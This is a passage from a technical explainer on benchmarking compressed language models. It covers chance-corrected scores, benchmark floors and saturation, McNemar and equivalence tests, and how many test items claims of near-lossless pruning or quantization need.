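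## When does a benchmark stop telling compression methods apart?

A benchmark stops separating compression methods when every compressed model scores at the floor, or when the benchmark is saturated and every compressed model scores close to the original. The floor is chance level on a multiple-choice test and about zero when the model has to write its answer. For example, a pruned Llama scored 0.9% on GSM8K before retraining. Scores can also fall below chance when a model has to write one of a few labels and often writes something else.

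Scores like these still produce a ranking, and an average over several tests can hide that most of the tests add only noise.

### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random among m options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

Solving for k gives the corrected score:

$$k = \frac{a - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

The corrected score is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect result. The 2:4 version of Llama-3.1-8B that scored 27.57% on MMLU has a corrected score of 3.4%.

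Exam boards have long used another form of the same correction, subtracting 1/(m − 1) of a point for each wrong answer. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, scores language models this way. When questions have different numbers of options, each question needs its own correction, as in *MuseBench* (2026). *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a study of quantized models, corrects its two-option and three-option tests before averaging them. There is some evidence that correcting for chance makes scores more informative. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher models, subtracted chance from accuracy on tasks with 2 to 34 options, and the adjusted scores correlated better with model size than the raw scores.

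The correction can't recover information lost in the noise from guessing. On a four-option test of 1,000 items, a badly damaged model that can answer 2% of the items and guesses the rest has an expected accuracy of 26.5%. One that can answer 5% has an expected accuracy of 28.75%, or 22.5 more right answers. Chance alone gives that difference a standard deviation of about 20 answers, so the worse model would score higher about one time in eight.

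If the same models had to write their answers and could not gain by guessing, they would get about 20 and 50 right. The standard deviation of the difference would be about 8 answers, and the worse model would almost never score higher. Offering four options therefore shrinks the gap by a quarter and more than doubles the noise.

Retention is especially misleading on tests with two answer options. If the original model scores 80%, a model that guesses on every question scores 50% and so retains 62.5% of the original's accuracy. A model that scores 65% retains 81%, although it has lost half of what the original scored above chance. A score of 76% would fall within the 5% tolerance that Jaiswal and colleagues use, although it is a loss of 13% of the above-chance score.

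### Models that give the same answer every time

The formula assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options when it doesn't know the answer, but many damaged models don't. In RTE, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with two possible answers. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), Llama-2-7B scores exactly 52.71% on RTE whether it is pruned to 70% sparsity with Wanda, SparseGPT or a method called SAFE. In *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025), the older LLaMA-7B also scores exactly 52.71% after each of three kinds of magnitude pruning.

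Six models wouldn't agree to two decimal places by guessing. They probably all answer "yes, it follows" to every question, since that answer is correct for 146 of the test's 277 questions, or 52.71%.

BoolQ is worse in this respect, because the answer to about 62% of its questions is "yes". A broken model that always outputs "yes" scores 62%, and one that always outputs "no" scores 38%. Changing the constant answer from "no" to "yes" adds about 3.5 points to an average over seven tests, a larger improvement than many pruning papers report.

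*ROSE* (2026) presents a variant of SparseGPT and describes the variant's advantage as increasingly clear at higher sparsity. For Mistral-7B at 80% sparsity, ROSE averages 38.70% over seven tests and SparseGPT averages 37.95%, while guessing would average 35.7%. ROSE's whole lead comes from BoolQ, where it scores 59.76% against SparseGPT's 53.91%. On the other six tests taken together, SparseGPT is slightly ahead.

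Some models score below chance when every answer is valid. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the Wanda-pruned model scores 18.5% on ARC-Challenge and 13.2% on OpenBookQA, two science tests with four options per question, so it must be favoring wrong options. This isn't very surprising for ARC-Challenge, because its designers kept only questions that simple word-matching programs had got wrong. A model with little left but word associations may well do worse on them than random guessing. The corrected score is then negative, and small improvements in scores below 25% are hard to interpret.

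Researchers can measure a test's floor instead of assuming it. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses two checks that would also work for compressed models. The first is a baseline that ignores the question and picks whichever option was most often correct in the training data. The second pairs each question with the options from a different question, which should reduce a model's accuracy to chance if it was using the questions.

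### C4 against the Pile at 70% sparsity

Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, asked whether C4, the standard calibration corpus, is the best one. They pruned the 7-billion-weight Llama-2-Chat with calibration text from C4 and three other collections of training text, the Pile, RedPajama and OSCAR. They then ran the pruned models on nine tests, with solved examples in the prompts.

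At 70% sparsity with Wanda, calibrating on the Pile gave an average accuracy of 17.1%, and calibrating on C4 gave 12.8%. Bandari and colleagues call the Pile's average significantly higher and cite it as evidence that C4 is not the best choice. The table shows where the difference comes from. The last column is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Test | Guessing | Original | C4 | Pile | Pile minus C4 |
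|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 5.76 | 2.69 | 2.39 | −0.30 |
| SVAMP | 0 | 38.67 | 2.00 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| MAWPS | 0 | 44.62 | 0.19 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| e-SNLI | 33.3 | 60.50 | 13.13 | 32.49 | +19.36 |
| ANLI R1 | 33.3 | 39.00 | 0.00 | 11.90 | +11.90 |
| ANLI R3 | 33.3 | 41.92 | 0.00 | 9.25 | +9.25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 62.08 | 21.38 | 21.70 | +0.32 |
| RACE | 25 | 65.01 | 25.28 | 25.40 | +0.12 |
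| WinoGrande | 50 | 51.22 | 50.12 | 49.72 | −0.40 |
| Average | 21.7 | 45.42 | 12.75 | 17.13 | +4.38 |

The pruned models solve almost none of the short arithmetic word problems in SVAMP and MAWPS, and they score within two points of guessing on CommonsenseQA and RACE. The Pile's overall lead over C4 comes from three inference tests, e-SNLI and the two ANLI tests, where its scores are higher by a combined 40.5 points. C4 leads by a combined 1.1 points on the other six tests, averaging 16.9% to the Pile's 16.8%.

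The inference tests ask whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. A model that wrote the same label every time would be right about a third of the time. Every pruned score on these tests is below that, and C4's score on both ANLI tests is zero, out of roughly a thousand questions each. A model can't get that many three-way questions wrong by misjudging them. It must hardly ever have written an answer that the scoring software accepted. (Bandari and colleagues don't explain the zeros.)

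If only a share v of the answers are valid, the guessing formula becomes

$$a = v\left(k + \frac{1-k}{m}\right)$$

With k set to zero, C4's 13.1% on e-SNLI is consistent with a model that writes a valid label 39% of the time and guesses which one. The Pile's 32.5% is consistent with a model that also guesses but writes a valid label 97% of the time. Both scores are therefore possible without any remaining ability to judge whether one statement follows from another. The Pile may still have better preserved the ability to write a valid label, which would make its model less damaged than C4's. Counting the valid labels would show whether it did.

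The table also has no error bars and gives a single result for each corpus. On SVAMP, the two corpora differ by two problems out of 300. The evidence that RedPajama is better than C4 is weaker still. RedPajama averages 13.3%, half a point more than C4, but only because of e-SNLI, and C4 does at least as well on each of the other eight tests. Guessing would average 21.7%, and no calibration corpus produced a model that matched that.

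Two of the tests in Bandari and colleagues' study were uninformative even before pruning. The original model scores 51.2% on WinoGrande, barely above guessing, so pruning could hardly lower its score. *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports 69.1% for the base Llama-2-7B and 49.0% after pruning with Wanda at 70% sparsity, so the questions aren't too hard for a model of this size. The study's prompts, its scoring or the model's chat training probably explain the low starting score.

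GSM8K, at 5.8%, had little more room for scores to differ. As a control, Bandari and colleagues pruned the model to 50% sparsity using random letters and digits as calibration text. Its GSM8K score was 4.0%, the same as with the Pile, but the random text halved its SVAMP score, from 28.8% to 14.3%. GSM8K scores in this set-up were too close to zero to distinguish even English calibration text from random characters.

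### What the results at 50% support

The comparison at 50% sparsity is much better. Bandari and colleagues ran it three times for each corpus with different random seeds and report a margin of two standard deviations. With Wanda, the Pile averages 38.2% (±0.3) and C4 36.6% (±0.4). The gap of 1.6 points is far larger than the variation between runs, so a lucky calibration draw is unlikely to explain it. The margins don't account for luck in the choice of test questions, though.

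Most of that gap also comes from tests that still work. MAWPS rises from 31.6% with C4 to 36.4% with the Pile, and e-SNLI from 49.3% to 53.8%. (ANLI R1 contributes a little too, but at 32.5% and 34.2% both models are probably guessing.)

With SparseGPT, the Pile's average lead is only 0.7 points, 39.7% against 39.0%. That lead comes entirely from SVAMP and MAWPS, where the Pile is ahead by 4.3 and 5.3 points; on the other tests combined, it trails. The Pile's advantage on short arithmetic problems appears with both pruning methods and is the best-supported result in the study. At 70% sparsity the Pile's average lead looks bigger, but every model scores close to zero on these two tests, so they can no longer support it.

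These tables show a modest advantage for the Pile over C4 in one chat model at 50% sparsity, mainly in arithmetic. This is narrower than the paper's claim that the Pile "consistently" beats C4.

When a model scores near a floor, pruning can appear to improve it, as the study's results for LLaMA-7B show. The original model scored 31.7% on ANLI R3. Bandari and colleagues pruned half its weights using ten different calibration sources, and all ten pruned versions scored higher, between 33.2% and 41.7%. Pruning more likely changed which label the model tends to write than improved its reasoning.

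### Scores too close to the original's

Benchmarks also saturate outside compression. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level observed. When the top models are indistinguishable at lower scores, the paper calls this stagnation, because the benchmark may still distinguish better models later. The study found that nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks were saturated.

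That share depends heavily on a setting in their index. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so 1,000 questions count as about 32. This makes score differences look much less certain than they are. Using the full number of questions left the order of the benchmarks much the same (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether one is saturated.

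For compression, the ceiling that matters is the original model's score, which may be far below 100%. A compressed model can match that score if the test is insensitive to the damage. *Dynamic Hybrid Sparse Pruning via Fine-grained Sensitivity Allocation for Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of removing four of every eight weights from LLaMA-7B. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions, the original scores 34.1% and the pruned models score between 33.7% and 35.6%. On HellaSwag, the original scores 76.2% and the pruned models score between 59.7% and 66.7%. Someone who looked only at TruthfulQA would conclude that removing half the weights did no damage. The paper sensibly treats its TruthfulQA results as inconclusive.

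### A flat curve and a cliff

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) shows what happens when compression continues past the flat region. It tests whether quantized models can use tools, which means calling functions, reading the results and deciding what to call next. The 67 main tasks are about the weather, and most have instructions in Polish and tool descriptions in English. Bielik-11B is a Polish model, Bielik-7B is a pruned and retrained version of it, and PLLuM-8B is a Polish model based on Llama. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

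| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-7B | 44.8 | 46.3 | 52.2 | 50.7 | 46.3 | 14.9 |
| Bielik-11B | 80.6 | 83.6 | 74.6 | 53.7 | 71.6 | 4.5 |
| PLLuM-8B | 19.4 | 17.9 | 10.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 1.5 |

For Bielik-7B, no difference between 8 and 3 bits is statistically significant. At 3 bits, the model failed seven tasks that it had solved at 8 bits and solved eight that it had failed. At 2 bits, it failed 21 tasks that it had solved at 3 bits and solved no new ones.

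The flat part of the curve is weaker evidence than the fall. With 67 tasks, the 95% interval for the 8-bit score runs from 33% to 57%, and the data are consistent with the 3-bit version being up to 15 points worse than the 4-bit one. Prejzner also didn't test the models at 16 bits, so the curve begins with a version that is already compressed.

At 4 bits, Bielik-11B failed 19 tasks that it had solved at 8 bits and solved only one that it had failed. Its score recovered at 3 bits, for reasons Prejzner couldn't identify, though the difference between 4 and 3 bits is no longer significant after removing pairs of tasks that share a prompt. PLLuM's score looks flat from 8 to 3 bits, but it had little room to fall because the model solved only 13 tasks at 8 bits.

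The same model at the same precision can look almost intact or badly damaged, depending on which tasks the benchmark includes. Of the 67 tasks, 15 are easy and 52 are hard. Going from 8 to 4 bits reduced the number of easy tasks Bielik-11B solved from 14 to 13, and the number of hard tasks from 40 to 23. A benchmark of only the easy tasks would have been saturated down to 4 bits.

At 2 bits, the smaller Bielik model overtakes the larger one, solving ten tasks while the larger solves three. Neither is useful as an assistant at that precision, so the reversal matters little in practice.

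Scoring rules can create a false floor or change the bit width at which scores drop sharply. In an early version of the Polish benchmark, some correct answers had decimals such as 7.76, and the software marked a model's answer wrong if the model had rounded an intermediate result. The sharp drop seemed to come between 4 and 3 bits. After Prejzner replaced those answers with ones unaffected by such rounding, the drop came between 3 and 2 bits.

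In a separate set of arithmetic tasks, the 8-bit Bielik-11B solved two of ten that each required four tool calls. It solved nine of ten if correct answers returned as numbers instead of text are accepted. The rule for extracting answers also matters, as Singh found with an uncompressed model. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), a 3-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B scores 68.3% or 22.1% on GSM8K, depending on how strict that rule is. It is worth reading some of the failed answers before concluding that compression has destroyed a skill.

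### Choosing a compression level and a test

Pruning papers often test several levels of compression, and the spread in scores between methods usually grows and then shrinks as damage increases. *CoCurve* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of removing whole components from Llama-3.1-8B, including random removal. It averaged accuracy over 12 multiple-choice tests, on which the unpruned model scores 65.2% and guessing would give about 30.8%.

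| Share removed | Worst method (%) | Best method (%) | Spread (points) | Methods within 3 points of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46.2 | 56.0 | 9.8 | 0 |
| 30% | 35.2 | 49.0 | 13.8 | 0 |
| 40% | 30.5 | 41.4 | 10.9 | 5 |
| 50% | 30.1 | 34.5 | 4.4 | 7 |

The comparison is most informative at 30%, where the methods are furthest apart and none has reached the floor. At 40% it still separates three methods from the other five, but it can't rank those five. At 50% the best model retains 53% of the original's accuracy by the usual calculation but only 11% after correcting for guessing.

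CoCurve, the paper's own method, is the best at every level, but at 50% its lead is small, with an average of 34.5% against 33.7% for an older method, LLM-Pruner. LLM-Pruner is ahead on commonsense, science and general knowledge, and CoCurve's higher average comes from the four reading tests, including BoolQ. After a short round of retraining, the 50% models score well above the floor and some change rank. The randomly pruned model reaches 43.2%, passing SlimLLM (42.0%) and SlimGPT (40.7%), which had both beaten it before retraining. Part of this change may reflect a real difference in how well the models recover, but we would also expect it if the earlier order was mostly noise.

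The best compression level for a comparison depends on the methods as well as the model. In *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025), LLaMA-7B at 70% unstructured sparsity averages 37.5% with Wanda, 43.6% with SparseGPT and 47.4% with the best variant of SparseGPT. Guessing would give 35.7%. That level works well for comparing variants of SparseGPT, but Wanda scores too close to guessing to be compared with a worse method. At 85% sparsity, one of the stronger SparseGPT variants in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* averages 34.9%, which is below guessing.

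An engineer who has to ship a model at a particular size can't freely choose the compression level, and a ranking from another level may not hold at that one. In Gong and colleagues' results, magnitude pruning beats random removal by 1.9 points at 20% and loses to it by 3.8 points at 30%. When the size is fixed, it is better to keep the level and change the test. If multiple-choice scores are all close to the original model's, a test with written answers will often show larger differences, since Wen and colleagues found that pruning breaks written answers first. If written scores are all near zero, easier problems or a multiple-choice test may give scores high enough to compare.

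*Signal and Noise* (2025) offers a ratio for making this choice, the spread of scores between models divided by the random variation in a single model's score near the end of training. Across 465 models and 30 benchmarks, small models' scores on benchmarks with a higher ratio more accurately predicted which of two large models would do better.

For pruned models, the comparable noise is the variation between calibration draws. In Bandari and colleagues' Wanda results at 50% sparsity, scores from the four calibration corpora differ by 0.16 points on WinoGrande, which is less than the standard deviation between draws for any one corpus (0.26 to 0.47 points). On MAWPS they differ by 4.8 points, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.5. MAWPS is therefore the better choice for a researcher who has time for only one of these tests.

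The same paper finds that a subset with fewer than half of a benchmark's questions can have a higher ratio than the whole. Researchers should choose the subset using models other than the ones they are comparing, because questions picked to separate two particular methods will exaggerate the difference between them. Dropping the questions on which all the compressed models agree would have this effect.

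## How many test items does a claim about a compressed model need?

Showing that a compressed model scores within two points of its original usually takes about 700 to 4,000 test items. Cutting the tolerance to one point quadruples that number. The number depends mainly on churn, the share of items that flip between right and wrong. It also depends on the claim, because showing that a model got worse takes a different test from showing that it stayed about the same.

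### Is the compressed model worse?

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the items that flip. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which model is better. If the two models are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a fair coin toss. The test calculates the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. This probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

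The hypothetical compressed model from earlier lost 90 right answers on a 1,000-item test and gained 85. A fair coin tossed 175 times has a 0.38 probability of landing heads at least 90 times, so this result is no evidence of damage.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied a one-sided version of the test, which detects only losses, to 17 altered or rerun models. The table gives some of their results on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, with 90% intervals calculated from their counts. The attention cache is the model's stored record of the tokens it has already processed.

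| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Lost | Gained | Net change (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | −0.10 to +0.14 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | −0.26 to +0.35 |
| 8-bit attention cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | −1.10 to −0.48 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | −2.10 to −1.37 |
| 2:4 pruned and retrained (base model) | 2,981 | 2,325 | −2.59 | −3.07 to −2.12 |

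Storing the attention cache in 8 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.79 points, but a fair coin would give such an uneven split about once in 59,000 tries. The model with 8-bit weights and activations had nearly the same churn (8.7% against 9.0%) and no sign of an accuracy loss. A rule that rejects any model with churn above 5% would have rejected both.

Comparing the models item by item makes the test much more sensitive. In the attention-cache comparison, it gives a standard error of 0.19 points. Using only the two accuracies, as if they came from separate sets of questions, gives 0.44 points. This figure is larger because it ignores that both models mostly get the same questions right.

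Kübler and colleagues claim too much when they say that their method can confidently attribute drops as small as 0.3 points to real damage. Their example is a 70-billion-weight Llama model with an 8-bit cache, for which the p-value is 0.025. This is weak evidence because they made 17 comparisons, and at a threshold of 0.05, about one comparison in 20 between equally good models gives a false alarm.

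### Combining several benchmarks

Adding up the flips from all the benchmarks works best when compression does a little damage everywhere. But nearly half of the 25,282 questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so damage to a smaller benchmark could go unnoticed. Kübler and colleagues therefore propose two other tests. One takes the benchmark with the most significant drop and uses simulation to allow for having picked the worst of six. The other, Fisher's method, combines the p-values from all T benchmarks into one number:

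$$\chi^2 = -2\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p_i$$

In their simulations, the worst-benchmark test was best at detecting damage to a single task, and Fisher's method ranked between the other two tests in both situations.

The choice of statistical test can change the conclusion. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with 8-bit weights lost 577 answers overall and gained 549, which gives a p-value of 0.21. On GPQA, a hard science benchmark, it lost 17 and gained four, and the worst-benchmark test gives a p-value of 0.014. The researchers report damage if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05, so this model counts as damaged. That rule can raise the false-alarm rate as high as 15%, although the rate was usually lower in their simulations. Choosing one test before looking at the results would keep it at 5%.

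### Is the difference small enough to ignore?

If McNemar's test finds no significant loss, the models may be equally good, or the benchmark may be too small to reveal a difference. With four flips, the one-sided p-value is 1/16, or 0.063, even if all four are losses, so the result can't be significant however bad the compressed model is. Prejzner found that three arithmetic problems per difficulty level could never give a two-sided p-value below 0.25, and built a longer set for that reason. Even the invented 1,000-item test, with churn of 17.5%, would detect a true loss of two points only about 45% of the time.

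A claim of equivalence needs a different test, and someone has to decide first how large a difference would matter. This is the equivalence margin. With a margin of two points, the researcher tries to rule out two possibilities:

1. The compressed model is at least two points worse.
2. The compressed model is at least two points better.

Two one-sided tests (TOST) is a procedure for testing whether two models are equivalent within a chosen margin. One test considers the possibility that the compressed model is worse than the original by more than the margin, and the other that it is better by more than the margin. Each test uses the 5% level, and the models count as equivalent only if the data rule out both possibilities. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

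In the invented example, the compressed model scored 0.5 points lower, with a standard error of √(0.175/1,000), or 1.32 points. The observed difference is 1.5 points above the lower limit of −2, or 1.13 standard errors (p = 0.13), and 2.5 points below the upper limit of +2 (p = 0.03). The data rule out a two-point improvement but not a two-point loss. The 90% interval, −2.7 to +1.7 points, includes zero and extends below −2, so the test shows neither that the compressed model is worse nor that it is equivalent.

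With this many answers switching between right and wrong, no result on 1,000 items could pass, because the interval would have been about ±2.2 points even if gains and losses had cancelled exactly.

A compressed model can also be significantly worse than the original and still equivalent to it within a chosen margin. The Llama model with the 8-bit cache is significantly worse, but its whole interval lies within two points of zero. Whether to use it depends on whether a loss of about 0.8 points matters. It would fail with a one-point margin, because the interval extends to −1.10. The 4-bit model fails with a two-point margin even though its measured loss is 1.73.

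Inconclusive results are common. In Singh's survey of 1,707 published comparisons, about 71% showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within two points.

### Calculating the number of items

If the two models are truly equal, the standard error of the difference on n items is √(churn/n). Singh uses this to plan the size of an equivalence test:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\,\sqrt{\text{churn}}}{\text{margin}}\right)^2$$

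The 1.645 sets the 5% error rate of each one-sided test, and the 0.842 gives each test an 80% chance of success. In one of Singh's experiments, GPTQ and AWQ versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 GSM8K problems, with average churn of 17.66%. For a two-point margin,

$$n = \left(\frac{2.487 \times \sqrt{0.1766}}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}730$$

so the experiment used little more than a third of the items that a claim of equivalence would need.

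This formula underestimates the number of items needed for the full procedure. Each of the two tests fails 20% of the time when the models are equal, and they never fail together, because one fails when the measured difference is too low and the other when it is too high. Both therefore succeed only 60% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80% and raises the requirement to about 3,780 items. The original 2,730 items are enough if the goal is only to rule out a two-point loss, not a two-point gain, since that takes one test.

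Both figures assume that the true difference is zero. If the compressed model is really one point worse, the test has to distinguish that loss from the two-point margin, which raises the requirement to nearly 11,000 items. If the true loss equals the margin, no number of items is enough. Even with the planned number of items, the claim is supported only if the model passes the test.

### Churn matters more than difficulty

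A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily need more items, because the formula includes churn and the margin but not the original model's accuracy. The table gives Singh's item requirements for a two-point margin at each benchmark's median churn, and the larger numbers needed for an 80% chance of passing both tests. MuSR tests reasoning about short stories, and IFEval tests whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit.

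| Benchmark | Models compared | Median churn (%) | Items, Singh's formula | Items for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Red Hat releases | 3.4 | 519 | 720 |
| GPQA | Red Hat releases | 4.8 | 749 | 1,040 |
| IFEval | Red Hat releases | 5.2 | 800 | 1,110 |
| HellaSwag | Community, 2023-era | 4.5 | 695 | 960 |
| GSM8K | Community, 2023-era | 7.7 | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| WinoGrande | Community, 2023-era | 9.2 | 1,416 | 1,960 |
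| MMLU | Community, 2023-era | 14.0 | 2,164 | 3,000 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU (the original models' median score is 37% on GPQA and 49% on MMLU), but by Singh's formula it needs about a third as many items. Treating the two models' MMLU scores as coming from separate sets of questions would raise the requirement from 2,164 items to 7,727.

Some benchmarks have too few items for a two-point margin. IFEval has 541 prompts and would need at least 800, although that estimate is based on only eight comparisons. GSM8K's 1,319 problems are enough by Singh's formula at median churn, but a quarter of the comparisons had churn of 19.8% or more, which requires at least 3,068 problems.

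The higher churn on MMLU than on GPQA in the table could come from the models and compression methods rather than the questions. Singh's counts imply that every MMLU comparison involved community quantizations of 2023-era models, while every GPQA comparison involved Red Hat's newer releases.

Kübler and colleagues tested the same models on both kinds of questions, and which kind had higher churn depended on the compression method. The 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B had churn of 7.6% on GPQA and 10.3% on MMLU-Pro, while the 2:4 pruned model had 31.6% on GPQA and 20.2% on MMLU-Pro. At 31.6% churn, Singh's formula gives about 4,900 items for GPQA, more than six times the figure in the table. It is therefore safer to measure churn on a few hundred items with the two models being compared and calculate the required number of items from that.

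### Making a test cheaper

Because only flips count in McNemar's test, Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original Llama-3.1-8B ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its choice of tokens, then removed the questions it always or never answered correctly. This cut the benchmark from 12,032 questions to 6,807 but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit quantization and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache.

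Removing the questions that the original model always gets right shortens the benchmark, but it also removes some of the clearest losses, because those answers can only flip from right to wrong. Accuracy differences are also larger on the shorter benchmark. If none of the removed questions would have flipped, a one-point loss on the full benchmark becomes about 1.8 points on the short one, and an equivalence margin has to grow in the same proportion.

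Running the same questions several times doesn't create new items. If a model gives the same answers in every run, counting ten runs as separate items multiplies the losses and gains by ten and makes the p-value much smaller without adding information. For models that sample tokens at random, researchers can average each question's score over the runs. They then decide at random, for each question, whether to swap the two models' averages, repeat this many times, and count how often the average loss is at least as large as the observed one. This permutation test also works for graded scores, such as the quality of a summary.

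### Matching the original's probabilities

Helcig and colleagues describe benchmarks as "a blunt instrument" for comparing models that are nearly intact, and define two standards of what they call statistically lossless quantization. A task-lossless model keeps its average benchmark score within the original's normal variation from run to run, which in practice means at least 99% of that score. A distribution-lossless model has to give nearly the same probabilities for the next token. Helcig and colleagues measure this by the expected acceptance rate (EAR), averaged over N positions in a text:

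$$\text{EAR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v}\min\big(P_i(v),\,Q_i(v)\big)$$

P and Q are the original and compressed models' probabilities for token v. If the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the compressed model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.9. This is the highest rate at which the two models could choose the same token if software coordinated their random choices. The target for distribution-lossless models is about 0.99.

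The distribution-lossless standard requires considerably more memory than the task-lossless one. Helcig and colleagues gave more bits to the layers most sensitive to rounding and looked for the smallest version of each model that met each standard. Four models with 8 to 70 billion weights needed an average of 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight to be task-lossless and 5.0 to 6.6 to be distribution-lossless.

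Their Qwen3-8B results show why they distrust benchmarks at this level. The 5.70-bit version, built to be closer to the original model, kept 99.3% of the original's average score, while the 4.72-bit version kept 100.3%. But the 4.72-bit version also generated 2.2% more reasoning tokens on GSM8K, which slightly increases the compute needed to run it. The 5.70-bit version showed no such increase.

Neither standard is a test of equivalence. The 99% threshold applies to an average over several scores, which can hide a larger loss on one of them. The task-lossless version of Llama-3.3-70B kept 99.1% on average, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 70.8% to 68.3%. A drop of 2.5 points on a benchmark with about 12,000 questions is very unlikely to be due to chance.

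Like KL divergence, EAR needs only ordinary text, so a shortage of test questions doesn't limit it. But it can't show whether the answers that differ are better or worse. It also measures agreement one token at a time. If two models had a 99% chance of agreeing on each token, independent of the other tokens, they would write the same 100-token answer only about 37% of the time.

### What published claims report

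Singh audited 17 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, taken from research papers, official model descriptions and software vendors' documentation. One turned out not to meet the inclusion rule. None of the other 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a measured number, such as the percentage of the score that the model kept.

None of the papers released item-level results for the benchmarks it used to support its claim, although three released them for other benchmarks. An outside reader therefore couldn't run McNemar's test or an equivalence test on any of the claims.

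Most of the evaluations had enough test items. Five claims couldn't be assessed because they came with too little information or used a measure that doesn't score items as right or wrong. Ten of the other 11 had enough items for a two-point margin, and would have had enough for a one-point margin too. The exception was the original GPTQ paper, which used 1,838 items but needed an estimated 2,010.

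No source reported churn, so Singh estimated it from other models. With a slightly lower estimate, GPTQ would also have had enough items. With the larger multiplier for passing both tests, GPTQ has too few items even at the lower-quartile estimate of churn, and the other ten still have enough.

These results show whether the evaluations were large enough, not whether the models passed. Singh pooled the items from all the benchmarks behind each claim, so an evaluation could be large enough for the overall average but too small for any one benchmark. The estimates for the two pruning papers are the least reliable because they use churn from 4-bit quantized models. But both papers used more than 12,000 items, which would be enough even if churn were several times higher.

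An earlier version of the audit found that four evaluations had too few test items. Singh had used the largest difference measured in each source as its margin, but withdrew the finding because nobody had chosen those differences as tolerances. Someone who sets the margin after seeing the scores can make almost any result look adequate or inadequate.

Singh proposes a five-line reporting standard for claims of equivalence:

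1. Declare a margin before the evaluation.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report churn beside the net change in accuracy.
4. Give the number of items used and the number required.
5. Release the item-level results.

The last line is the most useful, because anyone with the item-level results can calculate churn and run the tests for any margin. Results for a few thousand items take up only a few megabytes. The second line is easy to neglect. Singh's own worked example of the standard declares a two-point margin but gives no result for the equivalence test.

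### Scoring settings

All these calculations assume that the software scores both models in the same way. In Singh's test of an uncompressed model, the choice of answer-extraction rule alone changed the GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%. The stricter rule rejected 617 of the 1,000 answers, many because the model had written a dollar sign before the number.

On a separate set of 200 problems, switching from the looser scoring rule to the strict one changed 91 answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. Under McNemar's test, this would be overwhelming evidence of damage, even though both sets of scores come from the same model. Other settings changed scores in both directions. Turning off the chat template lowered the model's GSM8K score from 57.5% to 47.5% but raised its MMLU score from 41.5% to 46.0%. These results come from one small model, so the effects may differ in size on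 other models.

Using the same settings for both models removes most of this problem. But if compression made a model write dollar signs more often, the strict rule would still count that change in style as a loss of mathematical ability.

A faulty answer key can also produce a significant result. The false drop between 4 and 3 bits in Prejzner's first run had a p-value of 0.02. Kübler and colleagues found that a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. They suspect a bug in the software that ran the model, because the drop was much smaller when they used a different program.

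Adding test items doesn't correct errors like these, and can make a false result look more certain. In 36 of the public comparisons that Singh had to exclude, the original and compressed models had no test items in common, which nobody could have noticed from the published scores.

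## How does calibration text decide which weights are removed?

Most pruning methods delete the weights whose removal least changes a layer's output on the calibration text. If the text contains no code, a weight that the model needs for programming can look useless.

### The layer-wise aim

Choosing among billions of weights all at once would be impractical, so the software works through the model one layer at a time. Williams and Aletras write the aim for each layer as choosing compressed weights Ŵ that minimize

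$$\|WX-\hat{W}X\|_2^2$$

Here W is the layer's original weights and X is the activations that enter the layer on the calibration text. The expression adds up the squared differences between the original and compressed layer's outputs over every token. A constraint sets the amount of compression, for example by requiring half the weights in Ŵ to be zero.

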